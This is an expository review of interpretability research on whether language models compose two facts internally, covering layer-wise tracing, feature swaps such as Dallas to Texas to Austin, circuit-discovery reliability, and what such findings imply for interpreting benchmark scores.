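Researchers still disagree about whether larger models combine facts better. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports that two-hop accuracy on held-out facts was at chance for every model size tested, although the models knew the single facts almost perfectly. This result conflicts with the progress from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro only if that progress came from size alone. Newer models also learn from different and probably more varied text, which may present more facts as the second step of a chain.

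If so, even the strongest models may combine only facts that appeared in that role in their training data. Many texts identify an element by its atomic number, so the training data may have covered the second step of the Tesla question. To test for a more general ability, researchers could teach a recent model two invented facts in separate documents, as Balesni and colleagues did with GPT-4o. No such result appears to be available for the strongest models of 2026.

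Repeating the experiment with Shi's training method would help explain the failure. If a model trained this way could name the birthplace of Russ's spouse, the problem would lie mainly in how fine-tuning stores the first fact. If it still failed, that would support the view that a model must first be trained on the second fact as part of a longer chain.

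## The internal route of a two-hop answer, item by item

Even when researchers have removed shortcuts from a set of questions, a model's answers alone don't show how it reached them, so researchers have to trace each answer through the model's layers. Most start from a two-stage account, in which the early layers first identify the bridge entity. On the prompt "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", that entity is John Lennon, and the model identifies him at the word "Imagine". Attention then carries this information to the end of the prompt, where later layers apply the second fact and produce Yoko Ono.

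If this picture is right, the bridge entity should become readable before the answer does, and changing it should change the answer.

### Evidence for each hop

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately in three LLaMA-2 models. They used 45,595 prompts covering 52 combinations of relations. An example is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

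For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They then changed either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'") so that the phrase no longer referred to him. A model insensitive to the phrase's meaning would assign the name a higher probability in the original prompt than in the changed one half the time. When the song changed, the 7-billion-parameter model assigned the name a higher probability in the original prompt in 71% of cases at its best layer, and the 70-billion-parameter model in 78%. When the relation changed, the rates were 63% and 76%.

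For the second hop, the researchers nudged the model's state at the same token in the direction that most increases the log probability of the bridge entity's name. If the model uses the bridge entity, its predictions for the two-hop prompt should move closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured closeness as

consistency = ½ × sum over all tokens of (p₁ log p₂ + p₂ log p₁),

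where p₁ is a token's probability after the one-hop prompt and p₂ its probability after the two-hop prompt. Consistency rose in at most 64%, 65% and 61% of cases in the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, compared with 50% by chance. The evidence is therefore strong for the first hop and moderate for the second, and only the first became stronger with size.

In the smallest model, both tests succeeded in up to 46% of cases when the song changed, compared with 25% by chance. But if the tests were independent, their separate success rates of 71% and 64% would lead both to succeed about 45% of the time. The combined figure therefore adds little evidence that the first hop feeds the second within the same prompt.

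Relations differ widely in ways the averages don't show. Yang and colleagues report that models use the two-hop route in more than 80% of prompts for up to 23% of the combinations. But the cutoff they used for that count was 64% of prompts, which they got by multiplying 80% for one hop by 80% for the other. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 combinations passed this cutoff. One combination, which asks for a country's national anthem, passed in every model, with rates from 66 to 82%.

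These rates also don't show how often the route determines the answer, because the test of the second hop records only whether a tiny nudge moves the predictions in the right direction, not how far.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied when each entity appears in a model's internal states. They first dropped questions with an obvious shortcut, such as those the model still answered correctly from a shortened prompt like "The spouse of Imagine is". They then used Patchscopes, a method that inserts one of the model's internal states into a new prompt so that the model describes it in words. The new prompt lists names with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder for the state. If the model continues with "John Lennon", the state contained enough information to identify him.

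In six models from the Llama and Pythia families, this method recovered the bridge entity at the last token of "Imagine" in 46 to 75% of the questions that the models answered correctly. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first became readable there at layer 7.7 on average, and the answer at the end of the prompt at layer 16.9. Experiments that included blocking attention between the two positions showed that the information passes mostly through the middle layers.

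This order fits the two-stage picture. However, Patchscopes can make a bridge entity seem to appear earlier than it does, because the model runs further layers on the inserted state. During the test, the model could turn a state that encodes only "the performer of *Imagine*" into "John Lennon".

### Why the second hop fails

A model stores facts in the weights of particular layers, and each layer runs only once per forward pass. Biran and colleagues propose that some two-hop answers fail because the model identifies the bridge entity too late. If it identifies John Lennon only after passing the layers that could supply his spouse, it can't go back to them.

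The timing gives this explanation limited support. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed even though it could recall each fact on its own. But the delay was only 0.2 layers in LLaMA 2 7B, and in two of the six models the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier when the model failed.

The researchers therefore tested the idea with *back-patching*. They recorded a state from a later layer, inserted it at the same token in an earlier layer, and let the model continue, so that the state went through the layers in between again. For 32 to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token, at least one such patch produced the right answer.

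A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and an answer counted as recovered if patching worked for any one of them. The result shows that many failed answers are recoverable, but the rates would be much lower if the researchers had to choose the layers in advance. It would be useful to compare these rates with how often at least one of the 496 patches produces a particular wrong answer, such as the spouse of another singer.

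In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on synthetic facts and kept training it long after it had learned its training questions. The model began to combine facts only late in training, an effect called grokking, and it still failed systematically on combinations outside the pattern of its training data. Biran and colleagues describe its internal circuit as similar to their own two-stage route.

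*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026) examines that failure in an eight-layer model. The researchers created 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts connecting them, and trained the model on each fact on its own. They also trained it on 273,600 two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts, so the other 5% appeared in training only as single facts.

The model learned to answer new questions that combined two practiced facts. Much later in training, it also improved on questions in which only the first fact was unpracticed. When the second fact was unpracticed, accuracy stayed near chance however long training lasted.

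The problem arose above layer 5, after the model had formed a clear representation of the bridge entity. The researchers could increasingly replace that representation with one of the same entity from another fact and still get the right answer.

In the one-hop question "John Lennon, spouse", the name is in the prompt, so the lower layers can look up Yoko Ono directly and the upper layers only have to turn the representation of her into an output. In the two-hop question "*Imagine*, performer, spouse", the lower layers produce a representation of John Lennon instead. The upper layers then have to combine it with "spouse" to find the answer, which training on the single fact never teaches them to do.

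To check this, the researchers tried to predict the model's last-layer state from its layer 5 state with a single linear formula. The formula worked almost perfectly for one-hop questions, as it should if the upper layers only convert a finished answer, but much less well for two-hop questions.

They then tried two repairs. First, they trained only the upper layers on the unpracticed facts, using internal representations as input instead of names. This substantially improved the failing cases. Second, they built a looped model, whose top four layers share weights with the bottom four. Whatever the lower layers learn about John Lennon from his name is available again when he appears as a bridge entity. The table gives the accuracy of the looped GPT-style models in percent.

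| First fact | Second fact | Artificial symbols | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | 100 | 100 |
| Unpracticed | Practiced | 97 | 98 |
| Practiced | Unpracticed | 97 | 79 |
| Unpracticed | Unpracticed | 84 | 66 |

Looping repairs most, but not all, of the failure. In a looped Llama-style model, accuracy on two unpracticed facts was only 54% for symbols and 62% for natural language.

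The looped model also came to represent an entity similarly whether it read the entity or worked it out. The cosine similarity between the two representations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, rose from about 0 to 0.81. Shi's training method, which makes the state for a description resemble the state for a name, improved two-hop answers in much larger models. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a method with a similar purpose, which adds a "zero-hop" training task on the bridge entities.

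Unlike late timing, this account explains why the eight-layer model failed even though it formed the bridge entity in time. Its upper layers could not use the entity. The account also explains why back-patching can help, since the patch returns the bridge entity to layers that can look up facts about it. It also fits the experiments with invented facts, in which Llama 3 8B could sometimes apply a real second fact but not an invented one.

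Two-hop accuracy also depends on how the training text combines facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* trained a small GPT-2 model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, adding sentences that combined two facts about some of them. When these sentences left out the bridge entity, the model correctly answered 54% of two-hop questions about those people. When the sentences named it, accuracy was 2%, probably because the model could read the bridge entity from the text and never had to supply it internally. Mixing several formats raised accuracy to as much as 76%, but accuracy never rose above 2% for people who had not appeared in combined sentences.

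Even the 76% may not reflect composition. The model could have stored "the birthday of X's friend" as a single fact about X, and the researchers suspect it learned associations tied to particular people instead of a reusable procedure.

### Answers that become readable before the bridge entity

If the model finds the bridge entity before the answer, the answer should not become readable at an earlier layer than the bridge entity. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using Patchscopes on questions that chain two, three or four facts. For four-fact questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer was readable from layer 4.2 on average, at the last token of the prompt. The first bridge entity was readable only from layer 5.6, at the last token of the entity that the question starts from.

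On two-fact questions, the bridge entity appears at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. This is the expected order, and Liu and colleagues write that they observe no inversion there. But the answer came first in 37% of the individual two-fact questions for which both entities were readable. The share was 46% for three facts and 70% for four.

They propose that a model recalls many related facts at once instead of going through the chain one fact at a time. In their account, the early MLP layers do this at every token, recalling some facts more strongly than others. By the end of "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", the words already make some answers likely, even before the model has identified the performer. Attention in later layers then selects from the recalled facts. The bridge entity usually appears first in two-fact questions because that order is the most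 likely, not because the answer has to come after it.

Liu and colleagues liken the early trace of the answer to an intuition, and they tested whether this trace affects the output. They added noise to the starting entity, recorded the resulting states, and inserted them one at a time into an otherwise normal run. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than disturbing them at the starting entity. In Llama 3 8B, disturbing them at the starting entity had a much larger effect than at the last few tokens. A weaker model may therefore rely more on early associations, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

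The evidence for the inversion has weaknesses. Patchscopes sometimes produces random text from early layers, and many of the answers are countries or cities that such text could mention by chance. When the researchers kept only the 10% of outputs most similar to the question, the answer's average lead in four-fact questions shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity came before the answer on average for every chain length, with or without filtering.

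Even when an inversion is real, the model may still use the bridge entity. A direct association can make the answer readable early, while later layers still rely on the bridge entity to confirm it. The 37% is therefore better evidence against a strict order of steps than against composition, and it suggests that the model often uses both routes in parallel for the same answer.

### From Dallas to Austin

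Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" gives the most detailed view of two such routes. In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that favor naming a capital city. Together, the Texas features and the capital features activate features for saying "Austin". A second route leads from the Dallas features to "Austin" without going through the Texas features.

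The researchers tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features largely intact. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model no longer completed the sentence with a capital. The model thus represents the two parts of the question separately, as composition requires.

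"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the bridge entity, the state that connects the city to its capital. They identified the features for California from a prompt about Oakland, then activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento", which a stored link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced. Similar swaps worked with places other than US states, although some required activating the new features more strongly.

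One successful swap could be a special case. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a broader test in the opposite direction, using a published graph for the same question. In prompts about each of the 49 other states, the researchers suppress that state's features and insert features from the Dallas prompt. They compare features selected by people with those selected by a program, and use shuffled labels as a control to check how often an arbitrary set of features would appear to work.

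The Sacramento result doesn't show how much the original answer depended on Texas. The researchers set the Texas features to a negative multiple of their normal value, which can actively count against Austin, and added a strong signal for California. Together, these changes can override a direct route that would have been enough to produce "Austin" in the undisturbed model.

*ADAG* (2026) tested the same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by steering groups of model components one at a time. Steering a group with little influence left the probability of "Austin" at about 96%. Steering a group labeled "Dallas Texas" reduced it to 52.7%, with "Oklahoma" at 22.1% and "Atlanta" at 11.8%. The remaining support for "Austin" may come from a direct route or from information about Texas in other groups.

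### When an answer counts as composed

These experiments suggest three conditions for calling a particular answer composed:

1. *Knowledge*: the model knows both facts. Here, it can state that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.
2. *Control*: replacing the representation of the bridge entity changes the answer to the one that the second fact gives for the new entity.
3. *Necessity*: without the bridge entity, the direct route does not produce the right answer.

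The knowledge condition excludes answers that a model could not have reached by combining facts. If a model answers the two-hop question correctly but doesn't know where Dallas is, it must have used another route.

The control condition requires a specific prediction, because many kinds of damage can change an answer, and a change after damaging the representation of Texas is therefore not enough. The replacement must also contain the bridge entity but not the answer. An internal state taken from a question about Oakland could already include "Sacramento", and inserting it would then change the answer without the model applying the second fact.

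*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) shows how to exclude this possibility. The researchers gave Gemma-2-27B lists such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the model has to infer that it should name the capital of the city's country. They then replaced the output of one pair of attention heads with the output from a different task, in which the model names the calling code of a university's country. If the university was in Switzerland, the answer in the calling-code task was 41, but the predicted answer after the transfer was Bern.

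In one such experiment, the predicted capital became the model's top answer more than 40% of the time and reached the top ten at least 73% of the time. Before the transfer, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The heads must therefore encode the country in a form that later layers can use for either question. The 2-billion-parameter version of the model is much less accurate on these tasks and has only a weak, noisy form of this mechanism.

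The necessity condition is the hardest to test, because researchers have to remove the bridge entity everywhere without damaging the direct route. Removing Dallas would disable both the direct route and the one through Texas. Replacing the Texas features with their average over many states would leave the Dallas features in place, and it would be a gentler test than pushing the Texas features to negative values. But it might not remove Texas completely, because the model might also represent Texas in ways that don't appear in the graph.

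Claude's answer about Dallas clearly meets the control condition, and the model has almost certainly learned both facts. The published swap shows that the answer can depend on the model's representation of Texas, but not whether the model needs that representation to answer.

### Why the label is a matter of degree

As a simple invented example, suppose the route through Texas and the direct route each add points to "Austin". The strongest other answer always has 3 points, and the model gives the answer with the most points. Replacing Texas with California moves the points from the Texas route to "Sacramento".

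| Points through Texas | Points from direct route | Normal answer | Texas removed | Texas replaced by California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Austin | Other | Sacramento |
| 5 | 4 | Austin | Austin | Sacramento |
| 2 | 2 | Austin | Other | Other |
| 1 | 5 | Austin | Austin | Austin |

If 5 points come through Texas and 1 comes from the direct route, the answer meets both the control and the necessity conditions. If those numbers are reversed, it meets neither, and "shortcut" is a fair description.

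The other two cases fit neither label well. With 5 and 4 points, the swap gives Sacramento, so a researcher who tested only control would call the answer composed, even though the model would have answered "Austin" without Texas. With 2 points from each route, the model gives the right answer only because the two routes agree. It needs Texas to answer correctly, but Texas is too weak for the swap to change the answer to Sacramento.

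The share of the support that comes through the bridge entity is more informative than a label. In the four cases, it is 83%, 56%, 50% and 17%. Researchers would report this share together with the outcomes of the removal and the swap, because the share alone doesn't determine those outcomes. For instance, the answer with a share of 56% would need Texas if the strongest other answer had 5 points instead of 3.

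The effects of real routes may not simply add together. One route may become stronger when researchers weaken the other, as backup components do, and the features for Austin may respond only when several inputs are active together. The share would then depend on which route researchers removed first.

How much a model relies on the bridge entity for the same answer can also depend on the prompt. In Gemma-2-27B, the attention heads that carry the country, which is the bridge entity, had a larger effect when the prompt contained more solved examples.

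### Rates for individual items

The largest item-by-item classification comes from *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, in which Khandelwal and Pavlick examined two-step tasks that Llama 3 3B solved correctly. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and then a new input, without describing the steps. In one task, the input is a film and the answer is the year its director was born (1942 for *Cape Fear*). In another, the input is an English word and the answer is its opposite in Spanish.

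For each item, they used the logit lens to find how highly the intermediate value ever ranked among all tokens, in any layer and at any relevant position. The score is

compositionality = 1 / best rank of the intermediate value.

The score is 1 if "Martin" (for Martin Scorsese) is the top token at some point, and 0.05 if its highest rank is twentieth.

Across all the tasks, 82% of items scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. In four other models, the figure was between 77% and 85%. The 82% includes both low and high scores, so it is not the share of composed answers. Almost every item in the Spanish task had a readable intermediate word, while almost none in the film task had a readable director.

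Whether the intermediate value was readable depended strongly on how the model represents a task's inputs and answers. In some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding gives a vector close to that of the right answer. The better this worked for a task, the weaker the trace of the intermediate value, and this correlation accounts for 65% of the variation between tasks. If one such step leads from a film to the year, computing the director along the way is less necessary.

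A low logit lens score for the bridge entity is weak evidence that the model took a direct route. Biran and colleagues found that Patchscopes could recover bridge entities from early layers where the logit lens did not rank them among the top tokens. When Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated their own analysis with a version of Patchscopes, the general pattern held, but the correlation accounted for only 30% of the variation.

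They also tested whether the intermediate values affect the answers by moving internal states between tasks that share a first step, such as finding an opposite in Spanish and in German. In the items with a readable intermediate word, the score of the original answer fell by 0.95, but the score of the Spanish word for the inserted opposite rose by only 0.20. The inserted state therefore carried some of the intermediate word, but its main effect was to disrupt the original answer. In an arithmetic task, the moved state may have carried only the finished answer to its source problem, not the intermediate number. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that an answer meets the control condition.

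*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) covers a narrower set of 100 questions of the Dallas type. An automated procedure found features for the intermediate state in 97 of the graphs, and people who checked the other three found such features in two. Suppressing the features lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling their activity raised it, even on questions the model had answered incorrectly.

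The gap between 99 of 100 capitals and almost no films is too large for a single overall rate of composition to be useful. The two studies' different methods may explain part of the gap, but Khandelwal and Pavlick found a similar contrast between tasks with a single method. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, adds that ordinary text contains so many misleading cues that a reliable shortcut can look like a reasoning circuit.

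Swapping countries in Qwen2.5-7B changed the capital as predicted in 79% of pairs, which comes closer to a rate for the control condition. But none of these figures measures how many answers would have been wrong without the bridge entity. In some of the 99 questions with features for the state, the model may use the state but would have named the right capital anyway, as in the case with 5 points through Texas and 4 from the direct route.

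## What internal mechanisms show about a benchmark score

A benchmark score only counts right answers, so findings about a model's internals can change how people should interpret it. For example, they can affect whether people should take a score of 60% on two-hop questions to mean that the model combined two facts in 60% of cases. Benchmark designers often don't justify their interpretation. Only about half of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed discuss whether the benchmark measures what its designers intended.

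To argue from a mechanism that a score is misleading, one needs four premises:

1. Researchers have identified a mechanism in the model on certain items.
2. The mechanism causes the model's answers to those items.
3. It also produces the model's answers on the benchmark.
4. The skill named by the benchmark requires a different process, or would bring success on problems where this mechanism fails.

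If all four are true, the score is an inaccurate measure of the skill. Most studies of model internals address only whether a mechanism exists and whether it causes the model's answers.

### Whether the mechanism is real and causes the answers

The circuit researchers find for a task may depend on the method they use to search for it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two automatic methods to search five models for the circuits behind six tasks, including addition. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits), the circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

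A circuit may also consist of components that are necessary for every task. With one method, removing the attention heads and MLP blocks in a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, and with the other method the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from one example to the next. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in an example's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half of the task's examples.

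For arithmetic, this variation is less of a problem than it seems. If a model adds using many small rules, different sums should involve different neurons, because they satisfy different rules.

The best answer to these doubts is an intervention whose exact result researchers can predict. For example, a feature swap changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's prediction of a publication year from 1995 to 1998. Disrupting a component that every task needs would have been very unlikely to produce that particular year. Researchers can accept this result even if they disagree about the full list of components involved.

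These experiments show that a mechanism operates in particular cases, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their examples as existence proofs and a biased sample. Suppose attribution graphs gave a clear picture for 25 of 100 correctly answered questions and showed the model composing the answer in 20 of them. The share of composed answers among all 100 could be anywhere from 20% to 95%, because the other 75 are unexplained.

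Many circuit studies also use only prompts that the model answers correctly, which makes sense for explaining a score but not for predicting where the model will fail.

### Whether the benchmark's items use the same mechanism

A mechanism that produces the answer to "226-68=" may play little part in solving a word problem, and even smaller changes to a task can matter. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote variants of four tasks that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. They searched for a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. Only one of the two circuits did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7.

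In one task, the model had to recall which object is in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The evidence for arithmetic is limited to five pairs of task variants in Llama 3.1 8B. In three pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In the other two pairs, only one of the circuits did. In one comparison, a circuit for sums of three numbers also explained sums of two, but a circuit for sums of two did not explain sums of three.

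The circuit also depends on the choice of prompts. When Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of arithmetic and box prompts, the standard method produced a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so the model seems to handle the two tasks differently, and the single circuit contained parts of both mechanisms. A circuit's high faithfulness is therefore not evidence that the model answers all of a benchmark's questions in the same way.

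Researchers can avoid the problem of transfer by intervening while the model answers the benchmark's own questions. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, did this for ten benchmarks. For each of ten abilities, such as quantitative reasoning, they generated 2,000 multiple-choice questions and identified the 1% of MLP parameters in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that mattered most for answering them. They then set those parameters to zero and measured the effect on each benchmark:

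impact = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance accuracy).

If accuracy on a four-choice test fell from 70% to 52%, the impact would be the 18-point drop divided by the original 45-point margin over chance, or 0.40. On GSM8K, the parameters for recalling knowledge and understanding relationships had the largest impact, while those for quantitative reasoning had only a moderate one.

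Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that the GSM8K score depends on certain parameters, but not what those parameters compute. The model writes out its solutions on this benchmark, and parameters that help it recall facts may also help it write coherent text. The researchers removed as few parameters as they could to limit such side effects, but their result still does not show that GSM8K is a poor test of arithmetic.

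Models now write out their reasoning before most benchmark answers, so findings about direct answers may not apply to these. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) points out that written reasoning may not reflect the internal computation, so reading it is not a substitute for examining the model. Some systems also use tools. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends evaluating a system together with its built-in tools, so the score may not describe the network alone.

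### Whether the skill requires a different process

A model can solve a problem differently from people and still be competent at it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) calls the opposite assumption "mechanistic chauvinism". For example, a model with a general algorithm for addition would be competent even if no person adds that way. A model that relied on a huge table of memorized sums would not be, because it could not solve new ones. By this standard, Claude's score should not be discounted just because it finds 36+59 by estimating the sum and working out the last digit separately.

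We can avoid this objection by interpreting the score according to where the mechanism fails, not how people solve the problem. We then ask whether the mechanism works across the usual range of problems and beyond it. For instance, a learned link between Dallas and Austin does not help with a city that seldom appears in text alongside its state's capital.

Some skills are defined partly by how the answer is reached. A model that reaches every answer through a shortcut, for example, is not doing multi-hop reasoning, even if its score is high. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for psychologists, Lin (2025) asks for evidence about response processes for some uses of a model, but not all. Accuracy and reliability may be enough if researchers only want a model to classify texts, but claims about its psychological traits or cognitive mechanisms need more support.

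Lin also draws on a causal theory of validity that Borsboom and colleagues proposed in 2004. According to this theory, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. Many two-hop questions would be poor measures of composition by this standard, because if a model already answers a question through a shortcut, getting better at composition would not raise its score on that question.

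Other researchers think evidence about performance is enough. Burnell and colleagues deliberately define abilities by what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. To guard against misleading scores, they ask for private questions in varied formats. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, and that interpretability research offers only fragmentary evidence. He would define reasoning by its expected relations to other abilities, such as working memory, and check whether benchmark scores show those relations. If people use the score to choose a model for filling in tax forms, the score should also predict success at that task.

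In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) applies a similar test. His method estimates capabilities from many benchmark results, and he judges the estimates partly by how well they predict scores on different kinds of benchmarks.

Freiesleben's doubts about interpretability apply less to arithmetic than to reasoning in general. He lists addition among the narrow behaviors whose mechanisms researchers have identified. Combining two facts is also much easier to define than reasoning.

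Queloz and Beckmann object that a good record is too coarse a guide to an unfamiliar case. They imagine a doctor who consults a model with a 95% score on a diagnosis benchmark because her patient's illness is unusual. To use the model's record, she would have to know which earlier cases resemble this one, but that depends on the illness she is trying to identify.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out three conditions under which a score is a good estimate of performance on new questions of the same kind: the test questions must be independent of the model, they must be a random sample of that kind of question, and there must be enough of them. None of these conditions concerns how the model gets its answers, so if they are met, a model that gets 60% by using shortcuts should also get about 60% on new questions from the same source. Broader conclusions,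 such as that the model can combine any two facts it knows, need further assumptions, which evidence about mechanisms can support or undermine.

A broader conclusion is often easier to check with a behavioral test. For example, the simplest way to find out whether a model can add longer numbers is to give it some to add. But knowing the mechanism can help researchers choose the questions. Baeumel and colleagues found the kinds of sums that Mistral-7B most often got wrong by starting from the idea that models use only the digits one column ahead to predict a carry.

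### Applying the argument to three cases

Llama 3 8B correctly answers 97% of additions with numbers up to 300, apparently by combining many small rules. The score is accurate for sums in that range, even though the model does not use the method taught in school. It does not measure performance on longer numbers. The mechanism is a reason to test those, but it does not prove that the model would fail, because other components could compute the longer sums.

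When Qwen 2.5 32B miscounts a list of common words, a probe can usually still read the right number from its internal state. Its benchmark score may therefore understate what the model represents, though the model may not use that number. If the benchmark is meant to predict how often users will get the right count, the score needs no correction.

Claude answers the question about Dallas partly by identifying Texas as an intermediate step and partly by using a shortcut. A two-hop score is too high as a measure of composition if some of the correct answers come from shortcuts alone. The size of the error depends on the number of such answers, which researchers could estimate by testing each correct answer.

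### Correcting a score with item-level evidence

Suppose a model correctly answers 600 of 1,000 two-hop questions. For each correct answer, researchers replace the model's internal representation of the bridge entity and check whether the answer changes as predicted. It does for 420 of the 600, or 70%, so they classify those answers as composed.

The test will miss some composed answers and wrongly flag some others. Let s be the share of composed answers that it catches, f the share of other answers that it wrongly flags, and p the true share of composed answers. Then

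flagged share = s × p + f × (1 − p)
p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

If the test catches 85% of composed answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others, p is (0.70 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05), or 0.81, which is about 488 answers. The model still scores 60%, but it would score about 49% if only answers that are both right and composed counted. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

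The estimate depends heavily on the error rates:

| Composed answers caught | Other answers wrongly flagged | Estimated number composed |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5% | 488 |
| 95% | 5% | 433 |
| 75% | 5% | 557 |
| 85% | 20% | 462 |

By comparison, the uncertainty that comes from having only 600 answers is about 28 in either direction.

These error rates are rarely known, because measuring them requires knowing by some other means which mechanism produced each answer. Rai and colleagues automatically grouped prompts by which connections in the model influenced each answer. They tested this method on the seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other. The circuits for their groups clearly separated the two variants in four pairs, while random groups showed a boundary in two. The researchers treat their groups as hypotheses because they have no independent record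 of which mechanism the model used on each prompt. A test's error rates can be measured in small models built with a known mechanism, but the rates may be different in a large pretrained model.

Two-hop questions offer a partial solution. If a model answers correctly without knowing one of the two facts, it cannot have composed the answer, so the share of such answers that the test flags is an estimate of f. Questions about an invented person whose favorite programming language is a real one have no shortcut, so the right answers must be composed, apart from lucky guesses. The share of these answers that the test flags is an estimate of s.

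Both estimates could be wrong for ordinary questions, where the two routes often operate together. A test that detects composition when it is the only route may miss it when a strong shortcut supports the same answer. Researchers would also have to decide how much an answer must depend on the bridge entity to count as composed, and that decision would change s, f and the corrected score.
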